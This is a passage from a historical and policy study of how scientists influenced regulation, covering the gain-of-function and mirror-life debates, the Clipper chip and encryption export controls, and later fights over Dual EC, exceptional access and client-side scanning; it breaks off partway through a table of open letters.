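By the summer of 1977 most molecular biologists agreed on what to ask of Congress. Biologists never reached such agreement over gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen a new property, such as spreading more easily, often to help predict how a natural outbreak might develop. The argument began in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Researchers first tried a voluntary pause, as they had in 1974. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the bird flu pause lasted until January 2013, and that the United States government proposed new rules the following month. But the pause did not lead to a settlement like the one at Asilomar in 1975, and the two sides soon organised against each other.

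### Rival statements in 2014

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories admitted to accidents with anthrax and bird flu, and somebody found old smallpox samples in a Food and Drug Administration building. NIH had an expert panel for such matters, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but had not asked it to meet for two years. That July, NIH released 11 of the panel's members. A day later, 18 scientists, including several former panel members, published a statement as the Cambridge Working Group (2014).

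They wrote that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories. They wanted scientists to stop creating "potential pandemic pathogens" until somebody had assessed the risks and benefits and checked whether safer experiments could provide the same information. They also proposed a modern version of the Asilomar process as a starting point.

A rival group, Scientists for Science, soon replied that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely and could not understand disease without doing so. The group had 36 signatories, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, an article from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service. One signatory was Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the bird flu experiments.

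The two groups differed mainly over the burden of proof. The Cambridge group wanted the experiments to wait for an assessment. Their opponents replied that an accurate assessment would be difficult because the benefits of research are often unexpected and build up over time. This was a fair objection to demanding precision, but it also weakened their own case, because an uncertain benefit is a poor reason to risk a pandemic.

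### Who decided

Because the biologists disagreed, officials could choose which of them to believe. The White House and the health department made all the main decisions, and Congress never passed a law to settle the argument.

| Date | Federal decision | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | White House pauses new funding | Certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| 2017 | Officials replace the pause with case-by-case review | Proposals likely to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens |
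| May 2024 | White House merges and widens the rules, to take effect in May 2025 | More pathogens, and more kinds of experiment |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders a suspension and a new policy | Federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function research" |
| July 2026 | White House bans funding for the most dangerous work and requires outside review of borderline projects | Any biological agent, including mirror organisms |

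The 2014 pause gave the Cambridge group much of what it had asked for. Charles Stack, one of its charter members, wrote to NIH in support, and NIH (2014) published his comments. The 2017 rules let the work resume after review, which gave its defenders something too. Up to this point, the government was roughly compromising between two groups of scientists.

COVID-19 brought people into the dispute who cared much less about what either group of biologists thought. Some people suspected the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, while others thought the evidence pointed to infected animals. The United States had funded studies in Wuhan that altered bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that concern about those studies helped prompt the 2024 rules. The origin of the virus is still unsettled,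 but politicians concluded anyway that scientists should not supervise themselves.

Scientists still had influence over the 2024 rules. The biosecurity board began discussing reforms in January 2020, put them aside during the pandemic and issued its proposals in 2023 (Zimmer and Mueller, The New York Times, 2023). The final policy was narrower than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and a leading member of the Cambridge group, gave it an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but wanted the government to tell the public more about the risky work.

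The 2024 policy did not take effect as planned. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), accused researchers of using subjective readings of past policies to evade oversight.

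The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, but they took more than 14 months. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist, had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until he lost the job in August 2025. He told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing the deadline. The White House approved the new rules, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), on 20 July 2026. They ban federal funding for experiments that have, or run a substantial risk of having, any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if the results could seriously harm society. A single independent body must review projects that might fall under the ban. Its members will include experts in microbiology, law enforcement and national security, and the president's office has the final say over how agencies apply the policy.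 Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

By then the old opponents shared a complaint. Lipsitch said officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", Reardon (2026) reported in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology, which had organised the coalition of 1977, objected that the definitions were broad and the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous work was ambiguous (ASM, 2026). It offered to help write something clearer.

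The biologists who opposed Kennedy in 1977 benefited from delay because they could keep working while Congress argued. Delay now worked against researchers, since an executive order can stop grants at once. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of Reardon's article, reports that 40 projects were paused in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, kept such projects on hold until the agency had issued guidance and the review body existed. The review body was due in mid-October. The guidance was due in either mid-November or January 2027, because the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue it in one passage and 180 in another. NIH does not appear to have announced the guidance or the review body by early December 2026.

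Like the recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976, the new policy does not bind laboratories that take no federal money. The policy acknowledges that closing this gap would need a new law. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed replacing the older guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

### Warning about mirror life before anyone could make it

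Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things mostly use only one. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in Science, backed by a technical report that Zimmer (2024) put at 299 pages. They thought such bacteria might be possible within 10 to 30 years and could endanger people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody work toward creating them, and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would be safe.

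Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Some had spent years working towards the technology. Common Dreams reported that Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been trying to make a mirror cell and changed course after studying the risks. Her decision is better evidence of sincerity than a signature from someone who had no such work to give up.

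David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, helped to organise the group, according to Stanford University (2024). He already knew the gain-of-function dispute well. In December 2022 he, Jaspreet Pannu, Tom Inglesby, Lipsitch and two others had called for a "policy reset" in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022). Relman, Pannu and Inglesby signed the mirror-life warning two years later.

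Supporters of the warning set up a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to continue the discussion. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and at the University of Manchester that September, and the US National Academies began their own review. By then most of the argument was about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules might make better medicines, and the scientists who issued the warning did not want to ban them, but work on more complex molecules could also bring a whole organism closer. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than the broad agreement against it would suggest.

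Some biologists thought the warning was premature. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in Nature in 2025 that mirror organisms were a distant prospect and that fear of them should not hold back useful work on molecules. This is a serious objection to restricting the earlier steps, since people who need medicines from that work would lose out now, while the danger may be decades away. It is a much weaker objection to a ban on making mirror organisms, which would do little harm today.

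The United States has acted on the warning, but only in a footnote to its July 2026 policy. The footnote lists the creation of mirror organisms as an example of dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. Huxiu notes that no government has banned the work by law and that scientists disagree about whether governments should do so at this stage. Policymakers are still learning the basics. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, explains the subject to officials who may first hear of it in a briefing.

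### Asilomar after fifty years

In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar for a meeting called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. The agenda was broader than in 1975 and included synthetic cells, artificial intelligence and biological weapons, which Baltimore had excluded from discussion at the first meeting. Ethicists, social scientists and others from outside biology took part.

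Groups of participants drafted short appeals, which they called entreaties, instead of a single set of rules, and others could sign those they agreed with. One asked that nobody create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The meeting produced no common position on which gain-of-function experiments to allow, the question for which the Cambridge group had wanted a new Asilomar.

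A broad agenda made agreement harder, and the participants also had less reason to compromise. Unlike in 1975, nobody's research was on hold pending the outcome, and NIH had not promised to turn the result into grant conditions.

### Unity, timing or commercial interest

Disagreement weakened the virologists, because officials could find a distinguished scientist to support almost any policy. Still, unity explains less of scientists' influence than it seems to. Much of the field objected to the wording of the 2026 policy, and the objections have not changed it so far. The biologists of the 1970s were also divided at first, but their opponents had the harder task of passing a law.

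Commercial interest explains even less. Gain-of-function research was mostly government-funded academic work, yet its defenders fought as hard as any industry because they had grants, laboratories and careers to protect. The lack of a commercial stake may have hurt them, since no large industry lobbied with them. In the mirror-life case, the business interest is in molecules for drugs, which the warning largely did not cover.

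Timing is the best explanation for the contrast, mainly because it made agreement easier. In 2014 a pause meant stopping experiments that were already under way. In 2024 few scientists were trying to build a mirror organism, and those who gave up the goal could keep most of their other research. Relman, Pannu and Inglesby took part in both campaigns, so better advocates are unlikely to explain the difference. However, the mirror-life campaign has not yet faced the harder task of persuading a laboratory that is close to success and wants to continue.

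### Did people still believe the biologists?

Neither side's central claim about gain-of-function research has passed or failed the first test. The Cambridge group's most specific number, more than two incidents a week, covered all regulated pathogens, so it did not measure how often the disputed experiments would go wrong. Proof that COVID-19 came from a laboratory would strengthen the group's general warning, but proof of an animal origin would not refute it. The defenders' promise of safety is just as hard to check, because even a long period without a known disaster is weak evidence about the risk of a rare one.

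Officials kept consulting individual experts but trusted the profession less. Scientists must now state in writing whether their proposals meet the definition of dangerous research, and their institutions must certify the applications under penalty of law. The dispute did less damage among colleagues. Lipsitch went on publishing in Science, and microbiologists who rejected his conclusions still had to answer his arguments about risk.

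The mirror-life group has done better on the second test, since its proposal became federal funding policy within 20 months. The administration's existing hostility to risky biology may explain this as much as the group's standing does. The first test can't be applied yet because the group's technical claims are about something that does not exist, but critics can check the specific arguments in the long report. On the third test, John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" mirror life is a very bad idea. Glass had signed the warning himself, so the better evidence is that critics such as Zhu have mostly defended research on molecules and have not asked to build the organisms.

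## How did cryptographers defeat the Clipper chip and encryption export controls?

Unlike the virologists, cryptographers, who design and break codes, had a large industry lobbying beside them. Between 1993 and 2000, cryptographers, computer companies and several new civil-liberties groups got the United States government to give up a policy that would have let officials read encrypted messages and another that restricted the sale of strong encryption abroad.

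Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Engineers measure keys in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values and a 56-bit key about 72 quadrillion. Until the 1970s, two people had to share a secret key before they could write to each other securely. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford showed how to use two linked keys instead, one published and one private. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can read it.

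This made encryption practical for businesses and strangers, which worried the police and intelligence agencies. Under key escrow, a third party would hold copies of people's keys so that the government could still read their messages. Export controls classed encryption products as munitions, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad, and the department usually refused if the keys were longer than 40 bits. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States. But according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history written for the think tank New America, many companies could not afford to make two versions of a product and sold the weak one everywhere.

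### Academics and the National Security Agency

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing papers on cryptography might break the arms-export law. He gave only his home address, but he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The agency's director denied trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

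Hellman was due to present work with two students at a conference that October. Stanford's lawyer thought this was legal and promised to defend him, but told him "we can't go to jail for you", according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. Hellman gave the talks himself because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, and the students stood beside him on stage. Nobody prosecuted them. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or face two years in prison. It withdrew the order that June after protests.

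The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act to restrict cryptographic research. A declassified agency history calls his bill "dead on arrival", because neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted more military control over trade and research. Inman therefore needed the researchers' cooperation. A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer rejected compulsory review of papers. It proposed instead that authors send their papers to the agency when they submitted them to journals, but remain free to ignore its objections. One member, Davida, dissented, partly because he feared that voluntary review would become compulsory.

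By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two and settled both cases with the authors. Inman recalled that the voluntary review system lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with no lasting harm to research. Both accounts could be true, since a voluntary system can remain officially in effect after most authors have stopped using it.

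The NSA had more success with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the government approved for its own unclassified data in 1977 and that banks widely adopted. The agency pressed IBM, which designed the cipher, for a 48-bit key, and they compromised on 56 bits. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a 56-bit key in about a day by trying possible keys, but they campaigned unsuccessfully for a longer one.

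### The Clipper chip and its opponents

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative that police could tap, and AT&T agreed to use it in return for government orders. The White House announced the new chip, called Clipper, on 16 April 1993. It used a secret cipher, Skipjack, with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each keep half of every chip's unique key and release it to police who had legal authority for a wiretap. Nobody had to use Clipper, but officials hoped that large government purchases would make it the standard.

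The opponents already had organisations, whereas the atomic scientists of 1945 had to build theirs during their fight. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) dated from 1981. Mitch Kapor, John Perry Barlow and John Gilmore had founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in 1990. CPSR's Washington director, Marc Rotenberg, helped found the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in 1994. The opponents also included the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who organised by email and wanted to protect privacy by spreading encryption software.

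In January 1994 CPSR sent the White House a letter against Clipper from more than three dozen experts, including Diffie, Hellman and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the best-known public-key system. The group also organised online petitions, and one against the chip gathered over 50,000 names when few Americans used the internet. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for federal agencies, invited comments and received 320, of which two were favourable. NIST still adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard that February. The campaigners had shown broad opposition outside government, but they did not yet have the leverage to stop the chip.

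The White House defended Clipper mainly by saying it was voluntary. Opponents suspected that the government would have to make it compulsory, and Freedom of Information Act requests gave them FBI documents they could quote. EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* describes these documents, in which the FBI concluded that the government would have to make encryption of this type compulsory.

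### How Blaze got round the chip

Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and a colleague posted a neutral summary of an NSA briefing online when most people there were attacking Clipper. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the agency then invited him to its headquarters, gave him a plug-in computer card with a more advanced escrow chip to test, and agreed that he could publish his results.

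He wanted to know what stopped people from using the cipher without giving the police access. Two devices first agreed on a key for their conversation. The sender's chip then produced a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's serial number, a copy of the conversation key encrypted with the chip's own key, and a 16-bit checksum. A checksum is a short number calculated from other data to detect errors. The chip encrypted the whole block with a key that all the chips shared. Police who intercepted the block could read the serial number, ask the two agencies for that chip's key and recover the conversation key.

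The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid block. But it did not have the sender's own key, so it could check only the checksum, not whether the copy of the conversation key was genuine. Because the checksum was 16 bits long, a random 128-bit block had a one in 65,536 chance of passing.

A user could therefore feed random blocks to their own chip until it accepted one, then send that block instead of the real one. The other person's chip would also accept it and the conversation would work normally, but police would find a meaningless serial number and a useless key. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) measured 38 milliseconds per attempt, so finding an accepted block would take about 42 minutes on average. Sixty cards working in parallel would need less than 45 seconds.

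The trick took 42 minutes, which made it impractical for telephone calls, Clipper's main purpose, though not for email or stored files. It also did not help anyone read another person's messages. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued on 2 June 1994, made both points. NIST said the designers had known that a determined user could disable police access, and that criminals would choose easier methods, such as encryption without escrow. This was a reasonable defence of the engineering, but NIST damaged the case for the policy by conceding that criminals could easily avoid Clipper. The New York Times reported the flaw on its front page.

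### Two reports on the next escrow plans

The government soon proposed that private companies, rather than federal agencies, hold the keys, and began to call the system "key recovery". In October 1996 Vice-President Al Gore offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to build key recovery into later ones.

Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy. Officials had often defended their policy by citing secret information, which outsiders could not answer. Thirteen of the 16 members of the council's study committee had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate encryption policy reasonably without that information. The council's report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), recommended that no law prohibit any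 form of encryption inside the United States. It also proposed relaxing export controls but keeping some of them. Companies could export products stronger than DES quickly only to approved buyers who agreed to give the government access when the law required it.

In May 1997 eleven specialists, including Blaze, Diffie and Rivest, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997). They examined what any key recovery system would have to do, so officials could not answer them by fixing one chip. They argued that key recovery would make encryption less secure, more expensive and harder to use, and that nobody had experience of building secure systems on the scale the police wanted. Jim Dempsey, who worked at the group that organised the study, said it stopped officials from telling people "we know what we're doing. Trust us."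 He was not a neutral judge, but the study did move the argument from whether to trust the government to whether anyone could build the system safely.

### A lawsuit and a code-breaking machine

The export rules also applied to publishing software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules allowed the export of hash functions, which are used to check whether data have changed, but not of encryption. He wrote a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into an encryption system, and the government would not let him publish it freely. The EFF sponsored his lawsuit in 1995.

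In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in Bernstein's case that computer source code is speech, and that requiring a licence to publish it violated the First Amendment. When the government moved civilian encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, she struck down the new rules too. Her decisions protected little beyond Bernstein's own work, and a judge in Washington dismissed a similar case brought by the engineer Phil Karn. Oddly, the State Department had let Karn export a printed book of encryption programs but not a disk with the same text. An appeals panel upheld Patel in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision in September to rehear the case.

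The EFF also attacked the claim that 56-bit encryption was strong enough. In July 1998 it demonstrated a machine, built for less than $250,000, that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying one key after another. A small nonprofit could now break the cipher that the government had offered companies as a concession. The machine also weakened the advice in the Research Council's report, which had considered DES adequate for most businesses. Two months later, officials let companies export 56-bit products without promising key recovery, but by then many customers wanted longer keys.

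### The industry and the SAFE bill

Microsoft led the industry's lobbying, mostly through trade associations, and worked closely with RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption. They argued mainly that foreigners would buy strong encryption from somebody else. In 1993 a software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. The Economic Strategy Institute, a research group, estimated in 1998 that export controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years.

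Representative Bob Goodlatte of Virginia introduced the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) bill in March 1996. It would have prohibited compulsory key escrow and removed most export limits. The bill eventually had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House but fewer than the 290 votes needed to override a veto if every member voted. Congress passed neither SAFE nor the competing bills introduced by the FBI's allies. The industry coalition had enough support to threaten the administration but not to replace its policy. In September 1999 the White House surprised many campaigners by announcing that it would remove nearly all the export limits.

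| Date | Main export rule |
|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | Encryption is a munition; the State Department usually refuses licences for keys over 40 bits |
| Late 1996 | The Commerce Department takes over civilian products; companies may export 56-bit keys if they commit to key recovery |
| September 1998 | Companies may export 56-bit products without a licence or a key-recovery plan |
| January 2000 | Companies may export keys of any length to most private buyers, and programmers may publish source code much more freely |

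Some restrictions remained in 2000, mainly on sales to foreign governments and to countries under sanctions.

### What defeated key escrow?

Kehl and colleagues credit a broad coalition of technologists, privacy groups and companies, and call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to Clipper. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, argue that the industry's warning about lost foreign sales was decisive. In early 2021, they approached 55 people and interviewed 11, including former officials, executives and campaigners.

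The timing suggests that the technical flaw did not defeat Clipper. Blaze published in 1994, yet in 1995 the government specified 750,000 cards for a defence messaging system, all of the type he had tested, and it promoted new forms of escrow until at least 1997. A longer checksum would also have fixed the flaw by making guessing hopeless. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw. Clipper required special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free, and a central store of keys would have attracted thieves. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the system.

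Former officials give the best evidence for the industry's influence. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the government's working group on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". He said briefings for senior officials never treated the court cases as relevant to key escrow. Dorothy Denning, the computer scientist who had defended Clipper most prominently, also thought industry perhaps played the largest role. Only Richard George, a technical director at the NSA, clearly disagreed, crediting the court rulings and public anger over privacy. They were recalling these events more than twenty years later, and an official may prefer to remember giving way to an economic argument rather than to protesters.

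The companies were also less united than this explanation suggests. After Gore's offer in 1996, eleven of them formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and it grew to more than fifty members. Then foreign governments turned against the idea. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow. The European Commission rejected it that October, arguing in part that people who feared monitoring would stay offline. American companies could then argue more confidently that products with escrowed keys would not sell abroad.

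That warning about sales therefore depended on customers distrusting escrow, and cryptographers and privacy groups had done much to justify that distrust. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer when Clipper began, doubted that privacy groups and academics could have won alone, but said that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins". He also thought nobody had examined the sales argument closely, since officials couldn't credibly cite the NSA as an expert on foreign markets. Industry probably provided the political leverage, and cryptographers made its position respectable by giving reasons for it.

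Jarvis and Martin explain less about why the export controls ended. They follow the lawsuits only until late 1997, when they think the government gave up on key escrow, so their finding that the courts mattered little does not cover the May 1999 appeals court ruling. That ruling came four months before the White House relented and may have added to the pressure, though nobody has shown that it did.

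### Allies with different aims

The companies wanted to sell products and were willing to bargain. AT&T built the Clipper telephone while belonging to two industry groups that criticised the Clipper plan. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, joined the key-recovery alliance but attacked key recovery in The New York Times in 1997. He later said he had never objected in principle to some government access.

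The cypherpunks did object in principle, and they planned a boycott of AT&T. Many preferred writing software to lobbying, and their favourite tool was Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program that Philip Zimmermann released in 1991. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years because copies had spread abroad, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. The program made the export rules look unenforceable, but most people found it too hard to use. McConnell remembered it as "background noise" in policy discussions.

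Academics' careers depended on publishing, and some academics were comfortable working with the government. Blaze thanked the NSA in his paper for its openness. Denning led the outside experts who reviewed Skipjack and found it strong. She also argued that escrow balanced privacy against society's needs. Civil-liberties lawyers cared most about limits on state power, but they disagreed about whether to accept a bad law in exchange for protections.

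That disagreement split the movement in 1994. The FBI wanted a law requiring telephone companies to design their digital networks so that police could tap them. The EFF's policy director, Jerry Berman, believed Congress would pass some version of the bill and negotiated to improve it. EPIC and the American Civil Liberties Union tried to defeat it. Congress passed the bill that October as the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. One clause exempted telephone companies from having to decrypt a customer's messages unless they had supplied the encryption and held the key. Many EFF supporters felt betrayed. Berman left and founded the Center for Democracy and Technology, which later organised the 1997 study. The EFF moved from Washington to San Francisco the next year, in 1995.

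Berman's clause kept the law from being used to make escrow compulsory, and Kehl and colleagues call it a key win. But his critics were right that the law required telephone networks to be designed for easy wiretapping, which was a large concession. The split probably did less damage than it might have, because both groups still opposed Clipper and could fight it in different ways. The EFF took the government to court, while Berman's new group worked with companies and Congress.

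### Did people still believe the cryptographers?

The cryptographers' most specific technical claims held up well. NIST accepted that Blaze's method worked and disputed only whether it mattered. The EFF's machine confirmed the old warning that 56-bit keys were too short. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still force some websites and browsers to use the weak export-grade keys of the 1990s, which supported the claim that deliberately weakened encryption endangers everyone.

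Some other claims were less well supported. Critics had suspected the NSA of hiding a weakness in DES, but some of the agency's changes, other than the shorter key, appear to have made the cipher stronger. The industry's estimates of lost sales are hard to check because the government removed the controls. The FBI's predictions also looked exaggerated for years. Its director had told senators that encryption without key recovery would "devastate" the fight against crime, yet the official wiretap report for 2010 listed only six cases of encryption among 3,194 wiretaps, and police recovered the evidence in all six. Baker maintains that the serious harm has since begun to appear.

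Officials kept consulting cryptographers throughout the fight. Diffie testified to Congress within weeks of the Clipper announcement, and Zimmermann testified to the Senate in 1996. The NSA's decision to give Blaze a card is stronger evidence, because the agency had good reason to expect criticism from him. Inman, who had tried to restrict publication in the 1970s, told Corrigan-Gibbs in 2014 that he would now want strong encryption to reach businesses quickly. Hellman admitted that during the dispute with the NSA he had listened to his ego instead of trying to work out what was right.

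Specialists who disagreed about policy still accepted one another's technical work. Blaze published his paper at a conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society of computer scientists. The society's study of encryption policy, ACM (1994), had separate chapters on the views of the police, the intelligence agencies and privacy advocates. Denning lost the argument over Clipper, but her opponents mostly attacked the secrecy of the cipher and her trust in the government rather than her competence.

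## Have cryptographers kept their influence since then?

Cryptographers had won the public argument over key escrow by 2000, but the National Security Agency (NSA) kept looking for ways to read encrypted messages. In September 2013 reporters published classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Ball, Borger and colleagues reported that the agency had spent billions of dollars since 2000 on getting around encryption and had secretly introduced weaknesses into technical standards. Paul Kocher, a cryptographer who remembered the defeat of the Clipper chip, said, "And they went and did it anyway, without telling anyone."

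The best-documented case is Dual EC, a method of generating the random numbers from which computers make keys. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) trace its history in *Dual EC*. (Bernstein is the former student who sued the government over his Snuffle program.) NIST, the federal standards agency, made Dual EC a standard in June 2006, although academics in Norway and the Netherlands had already shown that its numbers were not properly random.

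Dual EC used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians can add points on such a curve together and multiply them by whole numbers. At each step the program held a secret number, *s*. It calculated *s*Q and released most of the result as its random output, then calculated *s*P to get its next secret number. If whoever chose the points knew a number *d* such that P = *d*Q, they could take one public output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing part to recover *s*Q, and multiply by *d*. Since *d* × *s*Q = *s*P, the result would reveal the next secret number and every later output. Nobody else could do this, because working out *d* from P and Q would take far too long.

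Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possible back door in August 2007. NIST kept the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. Dozens of commercial products included it, and it was the default in one from RSA Security, whose predecessor had campaigned against Clipper. The cryptographers had been right about the mathematics, but most assumed that nobody would use the standard, and they had not checked what companies were selling. Even in September 2013, experts told MIT Technology Review (2013) that it had always been too slow to catch on. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

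Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) reports that NIST "strongly" advised against using Dual EC once the documents were out. NIST later removed it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence replied that intelligence agencies naturally try to defeat their adversaries' encryption. That is a fair defence of code-breaking, but it doesn't explain why the NSA weakened a standard that American companies also used. The campaigners of the 1990s had stopped the government from openly demanding access, but they had no comparable influence over standards committees or private contracts.

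### Rogaway's complaint about his own field

In December 2015 Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, told his colleagues that they shared the blame for the spread of mass surveillance. "Cryptography rearranges power," he wrote in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, so cryptographers make political choices whether or not they mean to. He thought academics had retreated into elegant puzzles and problems that suited companies and governments. He contrasted them with the physicists who had taken responsibility for the atomic bomb, and urged cryptographers to work on protecting ordinary people's privacy and to think hard before accepting military money.

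One reply is that different research would have made little difference. The NSA mostly got around good encryption rather than attacking it directly, by obtaining keys, pressing companies to cooperate and breaking into computers before they had encrypted anything. Snowden said that people could rely on strong encryption if engineers implemented it properly. Companies' reluctance to use it was a bigger obstacle, and the British campaign group Privacy International says in *Fighting the global crypto wars* that it regrets not having pushed them harder. Theoretical work can also protect people in ways its authors did not plan.

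This reply is convincing about research topics but not about responsibility. Specialists found the flaw in Dual EC six years before the leak, and most then moved on. Rogaway was asking them to follow such a discovery with political work.

### Two more joint reports

Apple and Google began encrypting phones by default after Snowden's disclosures, and the FBI wanted companies to keep a way to access the data. Cryptographers responded with a joint report, as they had in 1997, when eleven well-known specialists wrote about the risks of key escrow. All eleven joined four others to publish *Keys Under Doormats* in July 2015.

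The fifteen authors argued that such access would reverse recent improvements in security. Many messaging systems now delete each key after use, so an attacker who breaks in later learns little, but guaranteed access would mean keeping keys or creating new ones. It would also make systems more complicated, and therefore more likely to contain mistakes, and give attackers a few very valuable targets. The authors also asked which governments would get access to a product sold worldwide.

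The best official answer came three years later from Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. They suggested that a messaging company could silently add the police to a suspect's conversation as an extra participant. The company would not need to weaken the encryption or keep a central store of keys, with the danger that brings, but the app itself would become untrustworthy. In 2019, 47 companies, organisations and experts objected that apps would have to deceive users about who was in the conversation.

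Ten of the 1997 authors also signed *Bugs in Our Pockets* in October 2021, with four others. In August 2021, Apple had announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. Searching material on the user's own device, where encryption does not protect it, is called client-side scanning. *Bugs in Our Pockets* argued that such scanning would put a surveillance tool on everyone's phone while abusers found ways round it. It also argued that whoever controlled the list could add political images as easily as illegal ones, and users couldn't tell.

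Levy and Robinson replied in 2022 that engineers could make client-side scanning safe in many situations. Apple had already proposed matching only images listed by child-safety groups in at least two countries, and reviewing an account only after about 30 matches. These safeguards would make mistakes much rarer and secret additions to the image list harder, but they would not stop a government from changing the rules by law. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

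### The European Union's scanning proposal

By then the European Commission wanted to make scanning compulsory. Its proposal of 11 May 2022 would have let member states order online services to scan for child abuse material, including those with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. Companies, campaign groups and security experts objected the next day in Article 19's *Joint statement on the dangers of the EU's proposed regulation* (2022).

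Scientists then began writing open letters. The table shows three of them, and there was another in May 2024.

| Date | Signatories | Proposal at the time | Main technical claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Over 300 from 32 countries, later over 450 | Compulsory scanning for known images, new images and grooming | No reliable way to detect new images or grooming; criminals can evade scanners or frame innocent people |
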